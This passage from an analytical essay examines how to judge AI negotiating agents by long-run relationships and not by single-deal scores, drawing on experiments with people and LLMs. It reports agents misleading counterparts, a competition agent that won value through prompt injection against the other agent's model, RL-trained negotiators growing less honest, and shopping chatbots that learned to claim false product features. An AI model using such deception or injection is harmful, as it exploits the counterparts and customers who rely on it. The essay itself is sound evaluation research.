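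In markets for expert services, customers often can't tell good work from bad even afterwards, which makes a record even less reliable. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 agents. Four experts offered treatments to four consumers for 16 rounds. Each consumer had either a big or a small problem but didn't know which, and an expert could profit by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. In half of the markets, consumers could recognise an expert they had used before, while in the other half the experts' labels changed every round. Consumers never saw each other's experiences, so this tests a private record of past dealings, which is narrower than a public reputation.

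When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, making them recognisable cut the consumers' total income over the 16 rounds from $160 to $55, below the $102 they would have had if they had stayed out of the market. When experts had no stated objective, making them recognisable raised the consumers' income from $103 to $184, and experts gave too little treatment somewhat less often. The consumers mostly chose by price and kept returning to experts that cheated them. In the human experiments that Erlei and Meub used for comparison, being able to recognise experts reduced overcharging from 79 to 62 per cent of cases and inadequate treatment from 73 to 64 per cent.

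### What the reputation belongs to

As a criterion for a test of cooperation, a reputation has a clear advantage over the gain in a single deal because it can include harm that took months to come out and the views of several counterparts. But the record also needs reports from others affected by the deals. Two suppliers' agents that fix prices together would give each other excellent ratings, so a record that leaves out their customers would reward the agents for price fixing.

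A reputation also builds up slowly. Suppose one agent behaves well in 95 per cent of its deals and another in 85 per cent. Even with perfectly accurate reports, a tester would need about 140 deals from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Agents that trade every hour would complete that many deals in about six days, while agents that trade once a month would take more than eleven years.

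An owner can also discard a bad reputation by giving the agent a new name. Under the beta formula, an agent with two bad deals and no good ones has a score of 0.25 and needs 26 good deals to reach 0.9. With a new identity, it starts at 0.5 and needs only 8. A marketplace could remove this advantage by starting every newcomer as if it already had two bad deals, but honest newcomers would then have to complete the extra 18 deals too. The marketplace could instead make identities expensive or hard to change, for instance by tying each agent to a registered company.

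If a reputation is attached to a model, evidence builds up quickly, because thousands of firms may use the same model. But the model alone doesn't determine conduct. In Erlei and Meub's markets with recognisable experts, GPT-5.1 undertreated consumers with big problems in every case when instructed to maximise its own payoff, and in 3 per cent of cases when instructed to maximise the joint payoff. A single reputation for GPT-5.1 would therefore misrepresent its conduct under both instructions.

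If the reputation belongs to the individual agent, it reflects those instructions, but it goes out of date when the owner changes them or replaces the model. The firm in Affonso's example that upgraded its procurement agent would have kept the old agent's good reputation while using a much less cooperative model. An owner's reputation would survive the upgrade, and the owner, who chooses the model and the instructions, would have a reason to protect it. But that reputation would mix the firm's good agents with its bad ones. I think the most useful record would be held in the owner's name, with every report carrying the date, the model version and a code that changes whenever the instructions do. A tester could then separate an agent's conduct before an upgrade from its conduct afterwards.

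## Renewal, exit and what happens after a deal is signed

How well an agent's counterparts carry out a deal, and whether they come back for another, are often better evidence about the agent than the ratings they give it.

A packaging contract might fix the price, quantity, cardboard thickness and delivery dates, but it can't cover everything. Economists call such contracts incomplete. The supplier still decides whose order waits when a machine breaks down, and whether to use any cheaper glue that would pass inspection but fail in damp weather. If agent B, the buyer that hides its forecasts, later needs an urgent extra delivery, the supplier can find a lorry or claim that none is free. B's price is known on the day of signing, but the damage from bad glue may not appear until spring.

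### The work that follows a bargain

Negotiation experiments usually end when the deal is signed. Hart and Schweitzer (2020), in *Getting to less*, reviewed the negotiation studies published in five journals from 2013 to 2018 and found that about half concerned a service, where most of the value comes after signing. None of those studies examined how the bargaining affected the service. Hart and Schweitzer then ran six experiments of their own.

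In one of them, 211 people at a university each played an employee and agreed a wage by online chat with an employer, who was really a research assistant following a script. For about half of the employees, the employer opened at 150 points out of a budget of 500 and raised the offer in steps to 250. The employer told the others at once that the wage was 250 and not negotiable. Everyone then had seven minutes to count the letter "e" in strings of random letters. Each correct count earned the employer five points and the employee nothing, so the total measures how much work people would do purely for this employer's benefit. Employees who had bargained counted 24.7 strings correctly on average, compared with 34.2 for those who had not.

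The table gives all six experiments. The last column divides the gap by the standard deviation, which makes the different tasks comparable.

| Task after agreeing the wage | People | Work after bargaining | Work after a fixed offer | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 211, university | 24.7 | 34.2 | 0.39 |
| Writing short essays (words) | 162, university | 96.4 | 132.6 | 0.43 |
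| Moving sliders on a screen | 259, online | 37.9 | 44.0 | 0.18 |
| Counting letters, some after meeting face to face | 190, university | 21.5 | 26.4 | 0.29 |
| Counting letters, after a contract with three terms | 188, university | 23.9 | 29.6 | 0.36 |
| Moving items on a screen | 232, online | 31.0 | 40.7 | 0.23 |

The gap is in the same direction every time, though in the two online experiments the unadjusted difference could be due to chance. It became statistically significant there only after Hart and Schweitzer adjusted for other factors, such as the wage people had expected.

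The loss is large enough to cancel the gain from a good price. In the letter-counting experiment with 211 people, bargaining reduced the employer's output by 9.5 correct counts, worth 47.5 points. An employer who bargained would have had to cut the wage by 19 per cent, from 250 to about 202, to break even, assuming the lower wage itself did not reduce effort further. Someone who recorded only the wage would count the whole discount as a gain for the employer.

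Hart and Schweitzer attribute the loss to a sense of conflict. People who had bargained were more likely to see the employer as a competitor, and each extra point of perceived conflict on a five-point scale went with about 12 fewer correct counts. Once the analysis controlled for perceived conflict, the remaining effect of bargaining was not distinguishable from zero. But they asked about conflict after the work was over, so someone who had stopped early might have described the employer as a rival partly to justify stopping.

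Meeting in person reduced the sense of conflict but did not clearly protect the work. The gap between bargaining and a fixed offer was 8.7 strings face to face and 2.2 by computer, a difference that could be due to chance. This is relevant to AI agents, which mostly communicate by text. Elfenbein and Curhan (2012), in *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, argue that negotiators should pay more attention to how the other side feels when they use text-only channels, because these remove tone and expression.

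Hart and Schweitzer's results may carry over directly when an AI agent bargains with a firm whose staff then do the work, provided the staff know how the price was reached. An AI supplier may react differently or not at all. A tester can check by giving the same supplier agent the same job at the same price, once after bargaining and once after a fixed offer. The experiments compared bargaining with no bargaining, so they don't show how much a gentle negotiator would gain over a harsh one.

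### How the other side feels

The effort people put into carrying out a deal depends partly on how the negotiation left them feeling. Psychologists call the social, perceptual and emotional consequences of a negotiation its subjective value. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) began developing a measure of it in *What do people value when they negotiate* by asking 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in a recent business negotiation and a recent personal one. Half of them listed nothing about the terms of the agreement.

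Fifteen negotiation specialists then sorted examples of the answers into piles, and a statistical analysis of the piles produced four groups. Curhan and his colleagues drafted questions for each group, tried them on 141 business students, kept the best sixteen and checked the structure on another 272. The result is the Subjective Value Inventory, which has four questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7, on each of these subjects:

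- **The terms:** satisfaction with one's own outcome and with the balance between the two sides, for example, or a feeling of having lost.
- **Oneself:** loss of face, a sense of competence, and whether one kept to one's principles.
- **The process:** whether the counterpart listened, and whether the procedure was fair and easy.
- **The relationship:** the impression the counterpart made, trust, and whether the negotiation laid a good foundation for the future.

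Process and relationship scores correlate at 0.83, so a tester short of time would lose little information by measuring only one.

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu tested the inventory on 104 MIT business students, who negotiated the fictional sale of recycling equipment for points. Near the end of the course, the students rated their earlier counterparts as possible teammates for a graded exercise. A student whose subjective value was one standard deviation higher gave a teammate rating 0.42 standard deviations higher. For the student's own points, the figure was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. When students were asked whether they would want the person as a business partner or stay in touch, the figures were 0.55 for subjective value and −0.18 for points, though the second could be due to chance.

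Students who did well against a counterpart were no keener to work with that person again. They had some sense of how well they had done, since their points correlated 0.25 with their feelings about the terms. But the correlation between points and feelings about the relationship was close to zero.

A student's own feelings predicted their choice. A tester therefore needs the supplier's ratings to predict whether the supplier will renew with agent A, and the satisfaction of A's owner is a poor substitute.

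In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those with higher subjective value after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart, even after controlling for first-round economic results. They were also more likely to want to negotiate with the same counterpart again, whereas first-round economic results were not associated with wanting to do so.

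That finding makes subjective value useful as an early measure, because it adds information about the next deal that the first deal's terms do not contain. The finding does not establish that the feelings caused the later gains, since good communication might explain both why people enjoyed the first round and why they earned more in the second. *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* (Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues, 2015) gives some evidence of carryover between deals. It found that an earlier profitable or unprofitable exchange changed people's feelings, their motives towards others and their opening positions in the next negotiation.

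In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) surveyed employees about the negotiation over their job offer, and again a year later. Higher subjective value in the negotiation predicted more satisfaction with pay and the job, and less intention to leave. The economic outcomes of the negotiation had no apparent effect on any of these.

Surprisingly, the money obtained didn't predict satisfaction with pay. One possible reason is that a considerate employer may both negotiate pleasantly and be pleasant to work for, which would make the negotiation an early sample of the employer's conduct. A buyer could read a supplier's first deal in the same way. But the employees supplied both the early and the late ratings, and employees who intend to leave may not do so.

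Good feelings about a negotiation can also be misleading. In the experiment with the three-term contract, Hart and Schweitzer asked about two parts of subjective value, the terms and the process. People who had bargained rated the process better than those with a fixed offer, 3.31 against 2.87 on a seven-point scale, but did about a fifth less work. They also felt more conflict with the employer. Hart and Schweitzer left out several parts of the inventory, including the relationship part, which comes closest to measuring that conflict.

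Feelings from one deal can also hurt results in the next when the counterpart changes. William Becker and Jared Curhan studied students in a laboratory and employees of a transport company who bargained repeatedly over fuel prices. According to MIT News' *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction*, those who felt proud after one negotiation did worse in the next one with somebody new. The effect was gone by the following day. A tester who pools deals with regular partners and deals with strangers could therefore mix two opposite relationships between feelings and later results.

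Much of this evidence comes from students. They made up both samples used to shape the final inventory and all the participants in its test at MIT. Of the 1,242 people in Hart and Schweitzer's analyses, 751 took part in a university laboratory and the rest did small online jobs. The survey of job offers and the fuel negotiations are valuable because they come from actual working life, but none of the studies recorded when a business relationship ended.

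An AI counterpart can also fill in the inventory, as counterparts do in some negotiation contests between AI agents. Its answers are useful if they predict what it does next, even if they don't reflect a feeling. A tester can check this as Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft did with people, by comparing the ratings after one round with the results of the next while holding the first round's gains constant.

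### Measuring relationships that are still running

Preferences and intentions are proxies for how long relationships last. Duration itself is hard to measure because many relationships will still be ongoing when the tester records it.

Suppose 100 relationships start together. At month 3, 20 end and another 20 can no longer be observed, perhaps because an owner replaced its agent or stopped sharing records. Of the remaining 60, 15 end at month 6. What share of relationships lasts beyond six months?

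Dropping the 20 unfinished cases gives too low an estimate of the share still running. It leaves 80 relationships, of which 45 are still running, or 0.56. All 20 dropped relationships had survived the first three months, so leaving them out removes successes from that period and keeps every failure.

The standard method, which statisticians call the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each relationship for as long as anyone was watching it. All 100 were under observation up to month 3 and 80 of them did not end, a survival rate of 0.80. Then 60 were under observation and 45 of them did not end, a rate of 0.75. Multiplying the two gives

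0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

This assumes that the 20 missing relationships ended at the same rate as the 60 that stayed, so that five of them had ended by month 6. The assumption fails if the missing cases differ from the rest. Owners have more reason to replace an agent that is doing badly, and its relationships may have been close to breaking down. The true survival rate would be 0.45 if all 20 had ended and 0.65 if none had. A careful tester would report those limits alongside the estimate. Even if the assumption holds, the margin of error with 100 relationships is about ±0.11, so a tester could not reliably distinguish an agent with a survival rate of 0.60 from one with 0.70.

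Average length is easier to get wrong, because averaging only the relationships that ended makes the agent's relationships look short. Those 35 lasted 4.3 months on average. The tester watched all 100 for a total of 480 months (40 relationships for three months each and 60 for six) and saw 35 endings, or one every 13.7 months. If the chance of ending is the same each month, the expected length is 13.7 months. With one deal a month, the continuation probability *w* is then about 0.93, well above the 0.5 at which cooperation becomes the better choice against a counterpart that never forgives.

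To use survival as a criterion, the tester would need to estimate it separately for each agent over the same period, such as a year.

### When renewal misleads

A counterpart renews when staying looks at least as good as leaving. That comparison depends on both how the agent behaves and what the counterpart expects to happen if it leaves.

After the supplier discovers what agent B has been doing, each of them earns 1 a month. The supplier would earn 3 a month if it could sell the same packaging to an honest buyer like agent A. Suppose setting up a new customer costs 20 in staff time and new printing plates. Leaving then gains 2 a month, so it pays only if the supplier expects to trade for more than ten further months. A supplier with a shorter outlook is locked in and renews with B, so B's renewal record looks the same as A's. If there is no other buyer, leaving brings in nothing and the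 supplier will accept 1 a month indefinitely. In a market where every supplier is in that position, every agent has a renewal rate of 100 per cent, and no test can correlate with a rate that doesn't vary.

A record of renewals is misleading when the counterpart is too weak to leave. A small supplier that sells most of its output to B's firm may accept a lower price at each renewal, and B would build up a long record of renewals by squeezing it. The squeezing may show in the terms, for example if the supplier's price falls year after year while the market price does not. A weak partner can also withhold effort. In Hart and Schweitzer's experiment with 211 people, employees could stop work whenever they liked, and those who had bargained worked for 218 seconds on average, compared with 273 for the others. Poor delivery may therefore be a sign of resentment even when the partner keeps renewing.

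Some renewals involve no decision because the contract continues unless someone cancels it. Others reflect a real preference that nobody should reward, as when two cartel members stay together for years.

The opposite mistake is to count a good relationship as a failure because the need for it ended. If A's firm stops making the product that went into the boxes, it will stop buying boxes, however well the two agents cooperated. The survival calculation can handle this if the tester treats such a relationship as leaving observation when it ends. Suppose 10 of the 15 relationships that ended at month 6 ended for this reason. The estimate becomes 0.80 × 55/60 = 0.73 instead of 0.60, a bigger difference than the one between the right method and the wrong one. Firms don't always give their true reasons for leaving, so it is safer to check whether the buyer kept buying packaging from someone else.

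Evidence on AI agents that can choose whether to keep a partner is scarce. In the repeated games that Liu, Tewolde, Yao and their colleagues ran, the rules decided how long two agents stayed together, so an agent could retaliate but not leave. Erlei and Meub's simulated markets came closest to offering a choice. Consumers running on GPT-5.1 could leave an expert they recognised, yet they kept going back to ones that had cheated them. Judging experts by repeat custom in those markets would therefore have rated some of the cheats highly.

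A tester can give the supplier's agent a cleaner choice. After each deal, the tester presents an offer from another buyer, with known terms and no switching costs, and raises it until the supplier leaves. A supplier that earns 3 a month from A should leave only for more than 3, while one that earns 1 from B should leave for anything above 1. The offer at which each supplier leaves distinguishes the two buyers even if both suppliers have renewed twelve times. Given how GPT-5.1 behaved as a consumer, the tester would also need to include a few obviously better offers to check that the supplier's agent takes them.

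## Choosing or training agents on the results of single deals

A firm choosing between purchasing agents A and B is unlikely to wait for a contract to come up for renewal before comparing what each has earned. Which agent looks better depends on when the firm makes the comparison.

### When the ranking reverses

A, the honest buyer, earns 3 a month. B, which misleads its supplier, earns 5 a month until the supplier notices after *d* months, and 1 a month from then on. Once *n* months have passed, with *n* at least as large as *d*, A has earned 3*n* and B has earned

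5*d* + (*n* − *d*) = *n* + 4*d*.

The totals are equal when 3*n* = *n* + 4*d*, so A catches up with B at month 2*d*. B gains 2 a month on A while the supplier is unaware, then loses 2 a month.

Suppose the supplier takes six months to notice. A six-month study would correctly find B ahead by 30 to 18, and a 24-month study would correctly find A ahead by 72 to 48. At twelve months the agents are level at 36, and a tester would conclude that honesty makes no difference.

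This calculation assumes that the supplier's response costs B as much as mutual defection would and never ends. Real responses may be milder. A supplier that pads its quotes slightly might leave B with 2 or 2.5 a month. If B earns *m* a month after the supplier notices, A draws level at month

*n* = *d*(5 − *m*)/(3 − *m*).

| B's monthly gain after the supplier notices | Month at which A draws level, if *d* = 6 | A's lead after 24 months |
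|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 30 | −3 |
| 3 | Never | −12 |

With these payoffs, B gains from deception unless the punishment lasts at least as long as the deception did. If the supplier punishes B for three months and both sides then cooperate, B stays 6 ahead of A permanently. If B instead misleads the supplier again each time it is forgiven, it earns 33 in every nine-month cycle, compared with A's 27.

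A supplier never punishes if its agent starts each month with no record of earlier orders. With such a supplier, B earns 120 over 24 months and A earns 72. B can get the same result by moving to a new supplier every six months, as long as the old suppliers don't warn the new ones.

Most relationships also have an uncertain end. If each deal leads to another with probability *w*, A's expected total is 3/(1 − *w*) and B's is (5 − 4*w*ᵈ)/(1 − *w*). A does better when *w*ᵈ, the chance that the relationship lasts long enough for the first punishment, is greater than one half. With a six-month lag, *w* must exceed 0.89, so relationships must last more than about nine months on average. If the counterpart notices immediately, *d* = 1 and *w* must exceed 0.5.

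### Winning every match and earning less

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested a subtler kind of exploitation on people. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four computer programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

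Two of the programs were extortionate, one strongly and one mildly. The strong one defected in the first round and after every defection by the student, and it cooperated only 54 to 69 per cent of the time after the student cooperated. So for every cent a student earned above the payoff for mutual defection, the program would earn about three. The two generous programs cooperated in the first round and whenever the student had just cooperated, and they sometimes cooperated after the student defected. Against all four programs, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

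The extortioners earned more than their human opponents, while the generous programs earned less than theirs. But the mild and strong extortioners earned only 20.8 and 19.2 cents a round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7 cents for the mild and strong generous programs. The students' total earnings imply that they made about 13 cents a round against the strong extortioner and 28 against the strong generous program.

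The extortioners must have been ahead after the first round. Defecting always earns more than cooperating within one round, and the students, who knew nothing about their opponents yet, cooperated at similar rates in both groups, between 30 and 40 per cent. The extortioners then fell behind because students cooperated with them less. Over the whole game, students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortioners and 67.7 per cent against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

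A student who cooperated 10 per cent less often against the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. An AI agent that only maximises its own points might give in where these students resisted.

Extortion also works better when the victim is in a weak position. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game with replaceable partners, in which extortionate players in the stronger position earned 27.1 cents and non-extortionate ones 22.1. Their opponents' earnings fell from 22.1 cents to 16.1. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people's attempts at extortion succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium,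 a combination of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Where it was not, cooperation broke down.

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested the effect of paying players to beat their partners. Pairs of students played 49 rounds. In some pairs, one designated player got €10 extra for finishing at least 10 per cent ahead of the partner. In others, either player could win the bonus, and the remaining pairs had no bonus.

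Without a bonus, players cooperated 55 per cent of the time and earned 23.1 cents a round. With either kind of bonus, they cooperated 35 per cent of the time and earned about 19 cents, a loss of roughly €2 over the game. Extortion paid only because of the €10 bonus. Extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them, and where only one designated player could win the bonus, they became less cooperative towards the end. Partners then rated how much they would like to play again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players in the group without a bonus averaged 2.0, and extortioners who alone could win a bonus averaged 5.1.

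### The selection argument

The bonus in that experiment worked like a leaderboard that ranks agents by how far they beat their counterparts. The worry about AI agents is that scoring them on single deals does something similar. The argument has four steps:

1. Tests of negotiating agents stop when the deal is done.
2. Some conduct that sours a relationship raises an agent's score on such a test.
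3. Choosing or training agents by that score therefore produces more of this conduct.
4. In a long relationship, the conduct costs the agent's owner more than it brings in.

**Tests cover only single deals.** *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between AI agents running nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low.

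Liang and Xu judged performance by four outcomes. Agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time. They took 2.98 rounds on average, where ideally rational bargainers would take 1.25. They achieved 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, or 66.2 per cent after a deduction for each round of delay. The models rank differently on the last two measures. Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7 per cent before the deduction, close to the best, but it was the slowest model and came last after it, with 50.8 per cent.

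All four outcomes can be measured when the contract is signed. They leave out delivery, any second contract, and whether the buyer misrepresented its demand, which a real supplier might discover from the next few orders. The two measures of joint gain also count a deal in full even if one side gets almost nothing. Liang and Xu examined the division of gains separately and found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. A supplier with a loss-making contract has a reason to skimp on the work or leave, but this test ended before it could do either.

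These are researchers' tests, and firms may use others when they buy or build an agent. Apart from any tests, some evidence suggests that people favor tough representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, people voted for representatives who mainly pursued their own subgroup's success and disregarded the risk to the whole community.

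**Conduct that sours a relationship can score well.** The best evidence comes from a competition that Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran 180,098 negotiations over matters such as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. They judged agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the joint value they created, the impression they left on the counterpart (subjective value) and the number of turns they took. GPT-4.5 rated each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and force).

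The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting text in its messages that the other agent's model treated as a command. It made counterparts reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than those positions allowed. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent for subjective value. The competition counted those ratings, so the agent lost ground in the overall ranking, but a firm that looked only at the price would have picked it.

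Another agent got a good price without damaging the relationship. It was instructed to analyse its own goals and the counterpart's priorities before bargaining, and it ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the counterpart's subjective value. Scoring agents on price therefore doesn't necessarily favour those that damage relationships, but it doesn't distinguish them from agents that get a good price in other ways.

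Lying doesn't always help even within one deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and in some trials only one side knew the other's price limit. Another model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). The better-informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 in all five off-the-shelf models, so they routinely misled the other side. But the less-informed agents took more than half of the available gain, because they opened with high demands and the informed side gave way.

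Miceli-Barone and his co-authors then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model attempted each negotiation sixteen times, and the training favoured the attempts in which it got the largest share of the available gain. Attempts that ended without a deal scored zero.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to negotiate as buyer or seller, without rewarding deception. A model trained as the buyer lowered the price by 45 per cent of the available gain in the condition it trained on, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A model trained as the seller raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In the second case the average price exceeded the most the buyer was willing to pay, so the buyer would have done better without a deal. The trained model's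 messages stayed bland while its offers became extreme, so most of the extra profit probably came from the offers, and the fall in honesty may have been largely a side effect.

They also trained one model to play both roles against itself. It then closed fewer deals, and the two sides' total gain fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available. In one condition, the seller's gain rose by 15 per cent of what was available, while the buyer's fell by 22 per cent.

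Training agents on the results of single deals can greatly improve those results. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2026)* reports that a mid-sized model trained on its economic results more than doubled the gains of larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The trained model also remained effective against stronger opponents it hadn't met in training. A developer selling negotiating agents would have good reason to try the same method.

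Similar pressure comes from training on an audience's first reaction. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content, such as misrepresentation or disinformation, rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. People also preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

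Writing sales pitches is the closest of these tasks to bargaining, and there the harm is less certain than the percentage increase suggests. One model's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent after training, but only from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent of pitches. On 1,024 test products, that is about fifteen misleading pitches instead of nine, which could be chance. The same model won hardly any more customers after that training. The rise was clearer on social media, where El and Zou found that the rate of disinformation in one model's posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, though it fell in the other's.

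People's ratings can also hide a bad outcome if they are collected too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots that advise shoppers. One version learned from ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed.

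Two hundred people then used one chatbot or the other in invented shopping tasks. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something rated it again after finding out whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
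| Value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

Judged on first ratings alone, the chatbots would have seemed equally good, with a slight preference for the worse one. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered the value they received, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues followed each customer through only one purchase, so their study covers customers discovering a deception but not the damage to a continuing relationship. It does show that people can reverse their judgement of an agent as soon as they learn one more fact.

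The net long-run loss from training agents on single deals is an inference. No experiment described here put such an agent into a long relationship to see whether it lost more than it gained, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues state that they did not study repeated games. The inference rests on the arithmetic of the crossing point and on experiments with people, such as Hilbe's, in which victims of exploitation withheld cooperation.

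Whether AI counterparts would hold back depends on the model. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30 rounds against the same four programs Hilbe used. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, so an extortioner would do badly against it. Two models that don't reason first, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, cooperated about equally with both kinds on average, and Llama tended to cooperate more with the extortioners. If a supplier's agent ran on a model like that, B could keep misleading it and never reach a crossing point. Erlei and Meub's simulated customers could be exploited in the same way.

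### Warmth already pays in single deals

The competition results also contain the strongest evidence against the selection argument. Warm agents did better than cold ones on the single-deal measures, earning more points, claiming more value for themselves and leaving counterparts more satisfied. If friendly agents get higher single-deal scores, choosing agents by those scores might unintentionally select for good relationships.

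Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmth helped because warm agents reached more deals. When a negotiation ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant ones more. Which kind of agent scores higher therefore depends on whether failed negotiations count. As an invented example, suppose a warm agent closes 80 per cent of its negotiations and earns 48 points per deal, while a dominant one closes 60 per cent and earns 60. The dominant agent leads by 60 to 48 if a firm averages only over signed deals, but the warm one leads by 38.4 to 36 if failed negotiations count as zero.

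Comparing only signed deals is also slightly unfair to warm agents. They presumably close deals with some difficult counterparts that a dominant agent would fail to persuade, and those deals probably have poorer terms. Part of their lower average may reflect which deals they closed rather than how well they bargained.

So a firm can cheaply reduce the danger, but not remove it, by counting failures and asking the counterpart for a rating, as the competition did. Warmth in these instructions means a friendly manner, and a friendly agent can hide a sales forecast as easily as a cold agent can. The shopping chatbot that misled its customers got good immediate ratings. If B were charming, its supplier might give it excellent ratings for the first six months.

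### Many deals really are one-off

An agent that sells a used chair will probably never meet the buyer again. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic in which employees' agents bought and sold real personal belongings without human involvement. They report that the more capable agents got better prices. In sales like these, the owner cares mostly about the gain from that one deal, so there is no point in waiting for a long-run measure.

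The choice of agent depends on the mix of deals. With the payoffs above and a six-month lag, B earns 2 more than A in each one-off deal and 24 less in each two-year relationship, so B is the better choice only if a firm has more than twelve one-off deals for every such relationship. A business that sells second-hand goods might have that mix, but a manufacturer with regular suppliers would not. Many of the firms using these agents also have regular suppliers. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, and a firm that buys from a supplier once tends to buy again.

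Even for one-off deals, this calculation counts only the owner's gains and losses. The person who bought the chair loses whatever the deceptive agent gained, and perhaps more. A firm may also be wrong about which deals are one-off, since strangers can read reviews and some customers come back.

### Agents that plan ahead

A capable agent might not need training to consider the long run, because it can work out that a supplier will remember how it was treated. If so, an agent that takes everything it can from a stranger might deal fairly with a regular partner, and its results in single deals would be a poor guide to how it behaves in a relationship.

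There is some evidence that AI models consider future dealings when deciding whether to cooperate. Liu and colleagues read the reasoning of models that had cooperated consistently in repeated games, and found that the models weighed the risk of retaliation and the total points over many rounds. The models did so whether they could see 2 past rounds or 80. In one-off games, Jung and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when told that future opponents would see their choice. For models without a reasoning step, the difference was 4 percentage points.

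Other models plan badly or only under some conditions. Jung and colleagues examined why Qwen3-8B defected and found that, as early as the third round of a 30-round game, it was comparing the payoffs of a single round, where defecting always scores higher. They then added one sentence to the instructions, reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game, and left the payoffs and rules unchanged.

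With the reminder, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous and with extortionate programs widened from 53 to 80 percentage points. Most of the change came from steadier cooperation with the generous programs, since the model already stopped cooperating quickly with extortionate ones. Llama showed no similar gain, but the published figures compare it with an average of two models, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. A reminder is easy to try, but these are small models playing a simple game, and nobody has tested whether one sentence would offset thousands of rounds of training on single deals.

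Agents also need memory to plan ahead. *SCARCE (2026)* describes AI agents that worked together on long coding projects. Agents running GLM-5.3 formed coalitions and returned favours only when they had memory that lasted beyond the immediate exchange. A single-deal test usually gives an agent no memory and no later deals, so it may show the agent at its most selfish. An agent that would have been an excellent partner could therefore fail the test.

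An agent that plans well is not necessarily honest, either. It would see that deception is profitable when the supplier is slow to notice, when the relationship is likely to end soon or when the supplier can't afford to leave. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round, when nobody could retaliate, as an agent that plans ahead would. That may be good for the agent's owner, but a supplier that learned of it would have reason to worry about the last months of every contract.

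## Early stand-ins and longer follow-up

A firm that wants to know whether its agent will stop cooperating with a supplier in the last months of a contract has to wait for those months, unless it can use an earlier measure instead. Medical researchers face the same delay when they test a drug meant to prolong life, because many patients survive the first years whatever treatment they get. They look for a surrogate, an early measure used in place of the late outcome, such as tumour size in place of death.

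### When an early measure may replace a late one

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) required that a test for a difference between treatments on the early measure also be a valid test for a difference in the late outcome. In practice, this means that once researchers know a patient's early results, knowing which treatment the patient received must not change their estimate of the late risk. The early measure must also be related to the late outcome, since otherwise researchers could not infer a difference in one from a difference in the other. Many researchers accepted any early measure that correlated well enough with the late outcome, but this is not sufficient because, as the earlier bounds showed, a test can predict an early criterion well and still correlate negatively with the final goal.

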